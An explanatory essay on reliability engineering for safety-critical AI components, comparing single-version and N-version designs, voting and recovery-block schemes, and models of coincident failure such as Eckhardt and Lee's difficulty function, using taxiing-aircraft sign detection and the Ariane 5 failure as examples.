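# Single-version and multi-version designs for safety-critical AI components

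## Versions, channels and the failures that copies share

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the flight controls of an airliner or the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers have long protected these systems with spare parts, so that if one pump or computer breaks, another takes over. Spares work less well for computer programs and trained AI models, because a copy has the same mistakes as the original. A designer can either rely on one program or model and put all the effort into making it good enough, or commission several different ones for the same job and combine their outputs.

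An emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft illustrates the choice between single-version and multi-version designs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses how the system recognises No Entry signs, which mark the parts of an airport that aircraft must keep out of. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and software turns the video into a series of images. A deep neural network, a program trained on example images instead of built from hand-written rules, then reports whether each image contains a sign. More software collects twelve of these results and confirms a sign if at least six are detections, and a controller alerts the crew. The main protection is still the pilots watching for signs themselves, and the system is a backup for when they are distracted. Pai's target is that it should miss a sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000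 taxi operations.

A *version* is one separately developed program or trained model that performs a given function. In the example, it is the trained network. Training a new network from scratch on other images creates a second version, but loading the same network onto another computer does not. A *channel* is one complete path from input to output. In the example, it consists of the camera, the image software, the network and the computer it runs on, the confirmation step and the controller. Pai's system has a single channel, so a fault in any of these elements can disable the alert.

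*Redundancy* means having more channels than the function needs, whether identical or different. *Diversity* means deliberate differences between versions, meant to make them fail on different inputs. The number of versions and the number of channels are separate decisions. If three computers in an aircraft all run the same network, the system has three channels but is a single-version design. A multi-version design needs at least two different networks, or a network and another program that does the same job.

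A *demand* is an occasion on which the system has to respond, and the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that it responds wrongly to one demand drawn from real use. What counts as one demand is partly a matter of convenience. For the sign detector, it could be a single image or the whole approach to a sign. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) use the longer unit in their mathematical review, *Modelling software design diversity*. For a reactor's protection system, one demand is the full course of temperatures, pressures and flow rates over the time in which the system must act. The *operational profile* gives the probability of each possible demand.

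### Random faults and design faults

Spare computers are a good defence against random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out memory chip. Suppose each of two computers fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on only one demand in a million. Littlewood and colleagues warn that complete independence is rare even for hardware. For example, one flooded equipment bay or one lost power supply can stop both machines at once. Engineers call that a *common-cause failure*, the failure of several channels from one shared cause.

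A design fault is different in kind. It is in the product from the start, and it is in every copy. In a conventional program it might be a wrong formula or a case the programmer forgot. In a trained network it might be a type of scene that the training images hardly covered. A network that no longer learns is a fixed mathematical function, as Pai explains, so the same input always produces the same output. If the network misses a sign in one particular image, it will miss the sign in that image every time, on every computer that runs it. Ten copies fed with that image give the wrong output ten times. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random does not fit this description exactly, since two copies can answer the same question differently. But both copies draw on the same probabilities, so a question that is hard for one is just as hard for the other.)

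The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a costly example of identical copies failing together. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on stand-by. Roughly 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The immediate cause was an error in converting a variable related to horizontal movement to a different number format. Engineers had left that conversion unprotected because they wrongly reasoned that a physical limit or a wide margin kept the value in range.

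The rocket was lost because of both the error and a rule in the specification, which required a unit to shut down its processor after any such exception. The Board traced this rule to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". The rule makes sense when a chip breaks, because the faulty unit drops out and a healthy one takes over. Here the spare ran the same code on the same flight, so the rule shut down two units that were both in working order. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributes the loss to errors of specification as well as design, which matters when judging whether a second version would have saved the flight. Another team might well have written a program that never hit this exception, but if it had worked from the same specification, it would also have built a unit that shuts itself down after one.

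A design fault that makes one copy fail sometimes spares another if their inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the software loosely in step. The second copy survived 82% of the failures that software had caused in the first. They also cite an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs that had made a program fail and ran it again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The Tandem figure is a poor guide to the sign detector, because many of those failures depended on a rare momentary state of the operating system that the other machine did not share. Pai's network has no such state, since it keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Two cameras mounted a metre apart might still help with a borderline image, but they would do little for a sign half covered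 in snow.

### How a fixed model can have a probability of failure

If a network is always right on some inputs and always wrong on others, it may seem odd to give it a probability of failure at all. The answer is that nobody knows which input will come next. Littlewood and colleagues put it this way: "systematic" describes the fault, which shows itself whenever the same circumstances recur, and does not describe the sequence of failures in use, which is as uncertain as any sequence of hardware breakdowns. The pfd of a fixed model is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

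pfd = Σ p(x) · e(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in real use, e(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the sum runs over all inputs. Pai proves that, for a yes-or-no detector, this quantity equals what machine-learning researchers call generalization error when each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0.

The sum is easy to follow in an invented world with only five possible images. Each image contains a sign that two different networks, A and B, have to find.

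| Image | Probability in use | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign, daylight | 0.70 | right | right |
| Clean sign, night | 0.20 | right | right |
| Sign in heavy rain | 0.06 | right | wrong |
| Sign against a low sun | 0.03 | wrong | right |
| Sign partly under snow | 0.01 | wrong | wrong |

Version A fails on two of the five images, but its pfd is only 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 because those images are uncommon. Version B has a pfd of 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07. Both fail together only on the snowy sign, so the probability of a *coincident failure*, in which two or more versions fail on the same input, is 0.01. Someone who assumed *failure independence* would multiply the two pfds and expect 0.0028. The true value is more than three times as large, and it cannot be calculated from the two pfds alone.

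If the aircraft moves to a northern airport where the five probabilities are 0.55, 0.25, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.10, version A's pfd rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the probability that both versions fail rises from 0.01 to 0.10, even though neither network has changed. A pfd is therefore always specific to both the model and its operational profile. Ariane 5 had the same problem. Its inertial software had worked well on Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. For an AI model, accuracy on a set of test images estimates the pfd only if those images appear about as often in the test as they do in service.

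Real images are too numerous to list, so engineers have to estimate the sum by testing, and they can easily go wrong by treating the results from successive images as independent. Pai's detector processes twelve images of each sign. If each image had a separate 10% chance of a miss, the chance of seven or more misses in twelve would be about 1 in 20,000, well within the target. But successive images of one sign look much alike, and the same version processes all of them. If the images were identical, the outputs would be too, and the system would miss 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the target. Pai accepts that the twelve results are not independent. He uses the calculation only to set requirements for the network, and insists that engineers check those requirements on real, correlated image sequences.

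Aviation has mostly declined to put such numbers on software. Pai notes that the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead call for a more rigorous development process the worse the consequences of failure would be. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, add that there is no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learning components. This is compatible with the sum above, which shows that a fixed model has a definite pfd under a given profile, whether or not anybody can measure it well enough to certify an aircraft.

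### The designs to compare

The simplest arrangement is one version on one channel. The AI component must then meet the whole safety requirement for its function by itself, and Fenn and colleagues consider this unlikely to be acceptable in aircraft unless the requirement is minimal.

A designer can keep the single version and add identical copies. Three computers run version A, and a voter passes on whatever at least two of them output. One computer can then stop working without affecting the alert. But all three copies still miss the snowy sign, and the network's own errors still contribute 0.04 to the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

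If those computers run three different versions, the same voter protects against design faults as well as dead computers. In this *majority vote*, or 2-out-of-3 arrangement, two correct versions outvote a wrong one. It fails when two versions make the same error on the same input. Some systems mix copies and versions. On the Space Shuttle, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle, four computers ran identical code and a fifth ran a completely different code base.

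A *1-out-of-2 pair* suits a function that has an obvious safe action, such as stopping a taxiing aircraft. Either channel can raise the alert, so the pair misses a sign only if both channels miss it. As a pair, versions A and B in the table would have a pfd of 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the better version alone. The drawback is false alarms, since the pair raises one whenever either version does. A pair is less suitable where no safe action exists, as when an aircraft is about to land. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, points out that two versions can reveal a disagreement but cannot settle it, so the system must shut down safely or use some further means of recovery.

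The last design pairs the model with a *monitor*, a channel that checks the model's output and can override it or force a safe state. This design is attractive because the monitor can be much simpler than the model. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical allocation in which the monitor meets aviation's most demanding assurance level and the complicated function meets a less demanding one. They doubt that this arrangement transfers easily to AI. Checking that an output lies within a plausible range may not be enough to tell whether it is safe, and a more sophisticated monitor is harder to verify. A monitor that repeats the whole detection task with a different network is in effect a second version, unlike one that only checks ranges. Littlewood and colleagues argue that the value of either kind depends on how likely it is to fail on the inputs where the main software fails.

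### The origin of N-version programming

Avizienis traces the idea of checking one calculation against another to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. In it, Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same computation to separate human computers, and thought the check would be even more decisive if they used different methods.

Avizienis began to turn this into a method for software at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 1975, modelling it on hardware in which several channels vote. He first called it "redundant programming". By 1977, when he and Liming Chen published their paper on it, the name had become *N-version programming*, which means building two or more programs separately from one specification and running them together, usually with a vote. (A group under Brian Randell at Newcastle had meanwhile developed a related method, the recovery block,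 which runs one program, tests the result and runs a differently written alternative only if the test fails.) In the UCLA method as it later developed, the programming teams may not talk to each other. They send questions in writing to a coordinating team, which keeps a record so that investigators can later look for how a shared mistake spread. Project managers may also require different programming languages, algorithms or tools so that, for instance, one faulty compiler cannot introduce the same error into every version.

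Avizienis and Chen based the method on what they called a conjecture, that independent work by the programmers would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". The claim is plausible and fairly modest, but it concerns faults, and reliability calculations depend on failures. Two teams can make different mistakes that cause failures on the same difficult input, as versions A and B might with the snowy sign. Multiplying their pfds assumes that the versions fail together no more often than they would by chance. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption on 27 versions of one program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* and found that it did not hold.

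## How a system combines the outputs of several versions

A system that runs several versions needs a rule for combining their outputs into one decision, and that rule determines which errors affect that decision. Each version of the sign detector on a taxiing aircraft can miss a real sign, with probability p, or report a sign where there is none, with probability q. A miss is the dangerous failure, while a false alarm may make the crew stop unnecessarily.

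### Pairs and majority votes

A 1-out-of-2 pair reports a sign when either version does. If each version has a small probability p of missing a sign and q of raising a false alarm, and their errors are independent, the pair misses a sign with probability p². It raises a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², almost twice the rate of one version. If the designer instead requires both versions to report a sign, the pair misses almost twice as many signs as one version but raises a false alarm with probability only q².

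A majority vote of three versions reduces both kinds of error. As Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, define it, the voter outputs the answer that more than half of the versions give, and outputs nothing if no answer gets that many. A yes-or-no detector always produces a majority, so the vote misses a sign whenever at least two versions miss it. There are three ways to pick the two that miss, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three miss with probability p³. The total is:

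3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The same formula with q in place of p gives the false alarms.

| Chance that one version misses (p) | Pair misses (p²) | Vote misses (3p² − 2p³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000298 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.01, a single version misses about 34 times as many signs as the vote. At p = 0.1 the improvement from voting is less than fourfold, and at p = 0.5 there is none. Voting therefore helps most when the versions are already good. The pair misses fewer signs than the vote and needs one fewer version, but it raises more false alarms. At q = 0.01, it raises one on about 2% of the scenes that contain no sign, compared with 0.03% for the vote.

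*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) applies the same arithmetic to whole programs. If each program has a 90% chance of containing no faults, the chance that at least two of three are fault-free is about 97%, and the chance that at least one of two is fault-free is 99%. Two fault-free programs always outvote the third, so it does not matter which inputs the third fails on. Bishop admits that this is "essentially a gambling argument", since the buyer of a particular system may get a set with too many faulty programs. The argument also suits small, carefully built programs better than image-recognition networks, which practically always get some images wrong.

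### The worst cases without independence

The formulas in the table assume that versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson rejected in their experiment with separately written programs. But some limits hold no matter how the failures overlap.

The pair misses a sign only when both versions miss it, so it never misses more signs than its better version does, and adding a second version to an existing one cannot increase misses. It can increase false alarms, because the pair raises every false alarm that either version raises. If the two versions never raise one on the same scene, the total is 2q. Diversity therefore reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a designer wants the versions to miss different signs but would prefer them to raise their false alarms on the same scenes.

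A majority vote can fail more often than a single version. Suppose three versions each miss a fraction p of 1,000 signs, which makes 3,000p misses in total. The vote misses a sign only when at least two versions miss it, so it can miss at most 1,500p signs. Its probability of failure can therefore be as high as 1.5p, compared with p for a single version.

A simple case reaches this limit. Suppose there are three kinds of difficult scene, each with probability p/2. Versions A and B miss the sign in the first kind, A and C in the second, and B and C in the third. All three versions are right in every other scene. Each version fails on two kinds of scene, so its failure probability is p/2 + p/2 = p. But two versions are wrong in every difficult scene, so the vote fails with probability 1.5p. If p is 0.1, the vote misses 15% of signs, compared with 10% for a single version and the 2.8% predicted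 by the independence formula.

The same can happen when the versions differ in quality. In the five-image world used earlier, version A misses signs against a low sun and under snow, with a failure probability of 0.04. Version B misses them in heavy rain and under snow, with a failure probability of 0.07. Suppose a third version, C, misses them in heavy rain and against a low sun, with a failure probability of 0.09. Exactly two versions fail on each of the three difficult images, so the vote fails with probability 0.10, and each version would do better alone. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail with a probability of about 0.012.

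Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, considered three classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category, that were each right on exactly 6 of 10 objects. They listed all 28 ways the errors could overlap. The accuracy of a majority vote ranged from 40% to 90%, compared with 64.8% for independent classifiers. The vote beat the independent figure in 12 of the patterns, matched the individual classifiers' 60% in 11 and fell below 60% in 5. These counts are not probabilities, and the researchers say that nobody knows which patterns are most likely in practice. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, extended the limits to larger groups and named the best and worst cases the "pattern of success" and the "pattern of failure".

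Majority voting works best when each classifier tends to be right where the others are wrong. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider this very unlikely in real classification problems, so an engineer should not count on it.

Brown and Kuncheva (2010) offer a more practical way to think about the overlap. They split the vote's error into the average error of the classifiers, minus a term for "good" diversity, plus a term for "bad" diversity. For three versions this works out as:

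vote's error = average error − ⅓ · P(exactly one is wrong) + ⅓ · P(exactly two are wrong)

A majority vote among three versions fails less often than the versions do on average only if inputs on which exactly one version fails are more common than inputs on which exactly two fail. Inputs on which all three fail don't affect the comparison, because they add equally to the failure rate of the vote and of each version. An engineer can estimate how common the first two kinds of input are by counting them in a set of labelled test images.

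### Wrong answers that differ

In a yes-or-no task, two wrong versions always give the same wrong answer. A system that reads speed limits can give many different wrong answers, so two wrong versions out of three outvote the correct one only if their answers match. If the sign shows 20 and the versions report 20, 50 and 70, there is no majority and the voter outputs nothing.

Versions that are wrong may choose different labels, which can greatly reduce the number of errors that go undetected. Suppose three versions classify signs using ten possible labels, each version is independently wrong 10% of the time, and every wrong label is equally likely. At least two versions are wrong on 2.8% of signs, but at least two agree on a wrong label on only about 0.3%. On the other 2.5%, no two versions agree, so the system can detect the error.

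Real errors are less evenly spread. Gao and colleagues give the example of a 20 sign that their models frequently misread as a 70 sign. If several versions make this error, they will agree on the wrong label, and a car may speed up where it should drive slowly. Other errors matter much less, such as mistaking a school crossing sign for a cycle crossing sign, since both warn of vulnerable people ahead. For a classifier, a dangerous failure is therefore a wrong label that the versions agree on and that has serious consequences. An unnecessary "no output" corresponds to a false alarm.

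But having no output is acceptable only if a safe action exists. For an aircraft about to land, having no output may be as dangerous as having a wrong one, and the relevant figure in the example rises back to 2.8%. One remedy is to have a spare that can take over. Littlewood and colleagues describe self-checking pairs, in which two versions compare their results and the pair withdraws if they disagree. A system with two pairs can tolerate the failure of any one of its four versions, but it still gives a wrong output if both versions in the active pair make the same mistake.

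### Recovery blocks

Votes and pairs run every version on every input. A recovery block runs one version at a time:

1. The system saves its current state and runs the primary version.
2. An acceptance test checks the output, and the system uses it if it passes.
3. If it does not pass, the system restores the saved state and runs an alternate version, whose output has to pass the same test.
4. If no version passes, the block reports that it has failed.

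The dangerous failure is a wrong output that passes the test. The test can also raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct output, but this usually only delays the system while it runs the alternate, unless the test rejects every alternate as well.

Suppose the primary and one alternate are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and the test accepts one wrong output in ten but never rejects a right one. If the errors are independent, the test accepts a wrong output from the primary on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. It catches the primary's other errors, on 9% of inputs, and then accepts a wrong output from the alternate on 0.09 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09%. Dangerous failures, in which the system uses a wrong output, therefore occur on 1.09% of inputs. On a further 0.81%, the test rejects both outputs and the system has nothing to use. More alternates would reduce the 0.81%, but could never bring dangerous failures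 below 1%, because the system turns to an alternate only when the test rejects the primary's output.

In *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, Melliar-Smith (1983) lists the method's assumptions. The specification must be correct, the test must detect errors, and the alternates must be independent of one another and of the test. Melliar-Smith worries most about independence, because a programmer who forgets a case when writing the program may well forget it again when writing the test.

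Good tests exist for tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. For a program that sorts numbers, the test can confirm that the list is in order and still contains the same numbers. But when a network finds no sign in an image, the only way to check is to look for the sign again. Afrin and Machida, in *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, use agreement as the test instead. Two fairly fast networks classify the image, and the system accepts their label if they agree. If they disagree, it runs a third network, a transformer (a type of model originally designed for language). In one of their experiments, a transformer called ViT took 7.6 milliseconds per image, compared with about 4 for each of the faster networks, so running it only when necessary saves time.

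Afrin and Machida propose two ways to settle a disagreement: either the transformer decides alone, or all three networks vote and the system drops the image if they give three different labels. The methods differ only when all three labels differ, because if the transformer agrees with another network, both methods output its label. The voting variant gives the same outputs as an ordinary majority vote of three and needs less computation, but its worst-case error probability is still 1.5p.

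### Weighted and soft voting

A plain majority vote counts every version equally, even though some are more accurate than others. In weighted voting, each version i has a positive weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The system outputs the label whose supporting versions have the largest total weight.

Weighted voting among three versions is mostly a way to break ties. If every weight is below one half, any two versions that agree outweigh the third, so the weights matter only when all three labels differ. The system then uses the label from the version with the largest weight. If one weight is above one half, the system always uses that version's label. Breaking ties is useful where the system must always act, but where a safe state exists, it replaces a harmless "no output" with an answer that only one version gave.

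Gao and colleagues choose weights according to risk as well as accuracy. They score each possible misreading by its probability multiplied by its severity, and give more weight to models whose misreadings carry less risk. They apply these weights to *soft voting*, which uses the confidence scores that a network produces instead of only its final label. If gᵢ(c) is the score, between 0 and 1, that version i gives to label c, the system outputs the label with the highest total:

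soft vote: largest Σ gᵢ(c)

weighted soft vote: largest Σ wᵢ · gᵢ(c)

Suppose three versions give "sign" scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.95, with the remainder in each case going to "no sign". A majority vote misses the sign by two to one. A soft vote, which adds the scores, detects it by 1.80 to 1.20. But if the scores are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.10, the majority vote detects the sign and the soft vote misses it by 1.25 to 1.75, because one version's high score for "no sign" outweighs the other two versions' small margins for "sign".

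The reliability of soft voting therefore depends on the scores, which Gao and colleagues warn may be poorly calibrated, meaning that a high score does not reliably indicate a correct answer. Its worst case is also worse than that of a majority vote. A soft vote is always right when all three versions are right, because each gives the correct label its highest score, but one wrong version can outweigh two right ones. If the three versions fail on entirely different inputs, each with high confidence while the other two favour the correct label only slightly, the soft vote fails on all of those inputs, with probability 3p, whereas a majority vote would be right on all of them.

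The designer can also adjust the balance between dangerous failures and false alarms by changing the alert threshold. If the alert sounds when the total for "sign" reaches 1.0, instead of requiring more than 1.5, the system will miss fewer signs and raise more false alarms.

### Correct versions that disagree

*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that versions can disagree even when all of them are correct. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so two correct programs that calculate the same quantity by different methods can get results that differ in the last digits. The difference is harmless until a program compares its result with a threshold. If a valve must open above 100 °C, a version that calculates 100.0001 opens it and a version that calculates 99.9999 keeps it shut. The two programs then follow different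 branches, and their later outputs may differ widely.

Brilliant and colleagues call this the *consistent comparison problem* and show that nobody can guarantee consistent results from versions that make such comparisons. Rounding the numbers first does not solve it, because two nearly equal values can still fall on either side of a rounding boundary. A vote of three correct versions can therefore end without a majority.

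Some tasks have several correct answers even when the arithmetic is exact. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a system that averages the two steering commands will drive straight into it. Pullum, in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, regards the lack of a way to handle multiple correct results as one limit on the practical use of N-version programming.

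Bishop points out that voting on each output separately is not enough when the outputs must be safe in combination, as with a set of railway signals. Suppose three trains are waiting to enter a station with two free platforms. Version A admits trains 1 and 2, version B admits 1 and 3, and version C admits 2 and 3. Each plan is safe, but every train gets two of the three votes, so a voter that treats the signals separately admits all three.

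The usual remedy is to make the versions vote at every important decision point and continue from the agreed value. Every version must then calculate the same intermediate quantities, which leaves the teams less freedom to solve the problem differently. Bishop says it is unclear how much this reduces diversity. He notes that identical copies often need such votes too, since their sensors may give slightly different readings.

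Many safety systems largely avoid the problem of correct versions disagreeing. Bishop explains that when a reactor is close to its shutdown limit, either decision is acceptable, and a small discrepancy between versions only delays the shutdown until conditions change a little further. In a 1-out-of-2 pair, the more conservative version triggers the shutdown slightly earlier. Continuous controls can allow outputs to differ within a tolerance, because feedback from the machine keeps the versions' outputs close. But the problem also makes service records harder to interpret. Littlewood and colleagues caution that some recorded disagreements may have been between versions that were both correct.

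### Matching detections before a vote

A similar difficulty arises with object detectors on almost every image. A detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds, but two good detectors rarely draw exactly the same box. The system therefore has to decide which boxes refer to the same object before it can count votes.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe a common procedure. The system puts the boxes from all N detectors into one list and groups those that have the same label and overlap enough. It measures the overlap by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The system then applies one of three rules to each group:

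| Rule | Keeps an object if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | at least one detector found it | keeps every detector's false alarms |
| Consensus | at least N/2 detectors found it | can drop an object that a minority found |
| Unanimous | all N detectors found it | one detector's miss is enough to lose the object |

The affirmative rule keeps an object if any detector reports it, which extends the 1-out-of-2 pair to any number of detectors. The consensus rule requires at least half of the detectors to report the object, so it is a majority vote with three detectors and the same as the affirmative rule with two. The unanimous rule requires every detector to report the object and gives the fewest false alarms. However, if three detectors each miss a fraction p of the objects, and they miss different ones, the unanimous rule can miss up to 3p of the objects. This makes it a poor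 choice where a miss is the dangerous failure.

The matching step can also cause errors. Take two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels. They share 80 pixels and cover 120 in all, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 4 pixels, the IoU drops to 60/140, or 0.43. If the system requires an IoU of at least 0.5, only the boxes that are 2 pixels apart match. Suppose three detectors find the same pedestrian and draw boxes of this size at 0, 2 and 4 pixels. The middle box matches both of the others, but the outer two do not match each other. Depending on how the software groups the boxes, it may count three votes for one pedestrian, or two votes for one and a single vote for another. With the second count, the system discards the pedestrian under the unanimous rule, although every detector found them, and may report the pedestrian twice under the affirmative rule.

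No voting rule can recover an object that every detector missed, even if the detections are matched perfectly. Nagao and Machida give an example with two detectors and an image of a person, a bike and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog. The affirmative rule therefore outputs the person and the bike, and the unanimous rule outputs only the person.

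## Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

How much a second version helps depends on how often both versions fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions built by teams that never communicate do not necessarily fail independently. Isolation prevents one team's mistakes from causing the other's, but the versions still tend to fail together because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

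### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee model each team's program as a random draw from all the programs that a population of programmers might write from one specification. They draw the next input separately, according to the operational profile.

The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the chance that a program drawn at random fails on input x. If 1,000 teams wrote the program and 30 of the results failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.03. (Eckhardt and Lee called θ an "intensity"; the name "difficulty" came later.) An input is difficult if many programs fail on it, whatever the reason.

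The expected pfd of one version is the average difficulty of the inputs that occur in use:

E[θ] = Σ p(x) · θ(x)

This is the earlier sum for a fixed model, with θ(x) in place of e(x), because until the team has written the program, we can only talk about its chance of failing on x.

Now suppose that two teams write one version each. Independent development means that the two draws do not influence each other, so on any particular input x both versions fail with probability θ(x) · θ(x). But the system has to deal with whatever input comes next, so the expected probability of a coincident failure is the average of this square over all inputs:

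E[θ²] = Σ p(x) · θ(x)² = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two pfds. Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, the average squared distance between θ(x) and its mean. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes coincident failures more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

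Suppose that θ is 0.1 on a set of hard inputs that make up 1% of real use, and 0 on all other inputs. One version then has an expected pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If versions failed independently, a pair would fail with probability 0.001² = 0.000001. But both versions fail whenever an input is hard and each gets it wrong, which has probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The pair therefore fails a tenth as often as one version, but 100 times as often as it would if failures were independent.

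The discrepancy arises because the first failure is evidence about the input. Before anything has failed, there is a 1% chance that the next input is hard. Once one version has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other version fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of a computer-controlled aircraft. Landing in severe wind shear, where the wind changes abruptly, is much harder to program for than level flight in perfect conditions. If one program fails, the aircraft is more likely to be in conditions like these, and the other program is more likely to fail too. In general:

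P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

In the example this is 0.001 + (0.000099 / 0.001) = 0.1. Hardware engineers use a similar quantity, the β-factor, which is the probability that when one channel fails, the others also fail from a common cause. Littlewood cites an earlier study with some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. He also describes a model by Hughes that applies the same reasoning to identical pumps. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for all pumps of that type.

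The gain from a second version depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In each row below, a single version has an expected pfd of 0.001, and inputs outside the hard set have a difficulty of 0.

| Difficulty of the hard inputs | Share of real use | Expected pfd of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

In the last row, every possible program fails on the same inputs, so adding a second version doesn't help. Versions fail independently only in the first row, where every input is equally difficult. That would require as many networks to misread a clean sign in daylight as a sign half covered in snow. Eckhardt and Lee thought constant difficulty unlikely in most applications. They also warned against taking a low average difficulty as a sign of independence, because independence depends on how much the difficulty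 varies.

### Votes among larger groups

For a majority vote of three versions, the formula 3p² − 2p³ still holds on each input with θ(x) in place of p, so the expected pfd of the vote is E[3θ² − 2θ³]. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they tried several invented distributions. In the one they considered reasonable for real software, on about 99% of inputs every program was right, 10% of programs failed on the hardest inputs, and the average pfd was about 0.0002. With this distribution, it took seventeen versions to bring the vote's probability of failure below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

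Adding versions can make a vote less reliable. On an input with a difficulty of 0.6, one version fails 60% of the time and a vote of three fails 64.8% of the time, because most programs get the input wrong. As the number of versions grows, the vote becomes almost certain to fail on every input whose difficulty is above 0.5. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, such inputs kept the probability of failure above 5 in a million however many versions voted. In another, the probability of failure was lowest with seven versions and rose when more were added.

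If no input has a difficulty above 0.5, a majority vote is at least as reliable on average as a single version. The bad combinations described earlier, in which a vote fails 1.5 times as often as each of its versions, can still occur, but they are not typical of the population.

### Two different development processes

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways, for example by using different programming languages or testing methods. Each development process makes some programs more likely and others less likely, so each has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. If one team uses process A and the other uses process B, the expected probability of a coincident failure is:

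E[θA · θB] = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The *covariance*, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier than average for the other. With a negative covariance, the pair would fail less often than independence predicts, which cannot happen on average in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

To see how different the two processes must be, suppose each has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, but their hard inputs may differ.

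| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Expected pfd of the pair | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 | positive |
| 50% | 0.00005 | positive |
| 1% | 0.000001 | zero |
| 0% | 0 | negative |

Moving half of B's hard inputs elsewhere halves the pair's pfd but leaves it at fifty times the independence figure. The covariance reaches zero when A's hard inputs are no more likely than any other input to be hard for B. It is negative only if B does better than usual on A's hard inputs. A designer might try this by training one network mainly on snowy images and another mainly on images with a low sun. But if both networks also do badly in heavy rain, those shared failures could easily make the covariance positive again.

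Difficulty functions that differ are therefore not enough to produce negative covariance, although *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) suggests that they are when it applies the model to neural networks. Littlewood and colleagues expect the covariance to be positive in practice, and see no way at present to justify assuming otherwise for a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call "rather a contrived one". That calculation needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than any real project would have.

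Using two processes can help even if the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, a mixed pair has an expected pfd no higher than the average of the expected pfds for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions, though it can be higher than that of the better pair. Suppose A has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs, as before, while B has a difficulty of 0.2 on those inputs and 0.5 on another 5%. Although most of B's failures occur where A never fails, an A version and a B version fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, compared with 0.0001 for two A versions, so the designer would do better to use process A twice.

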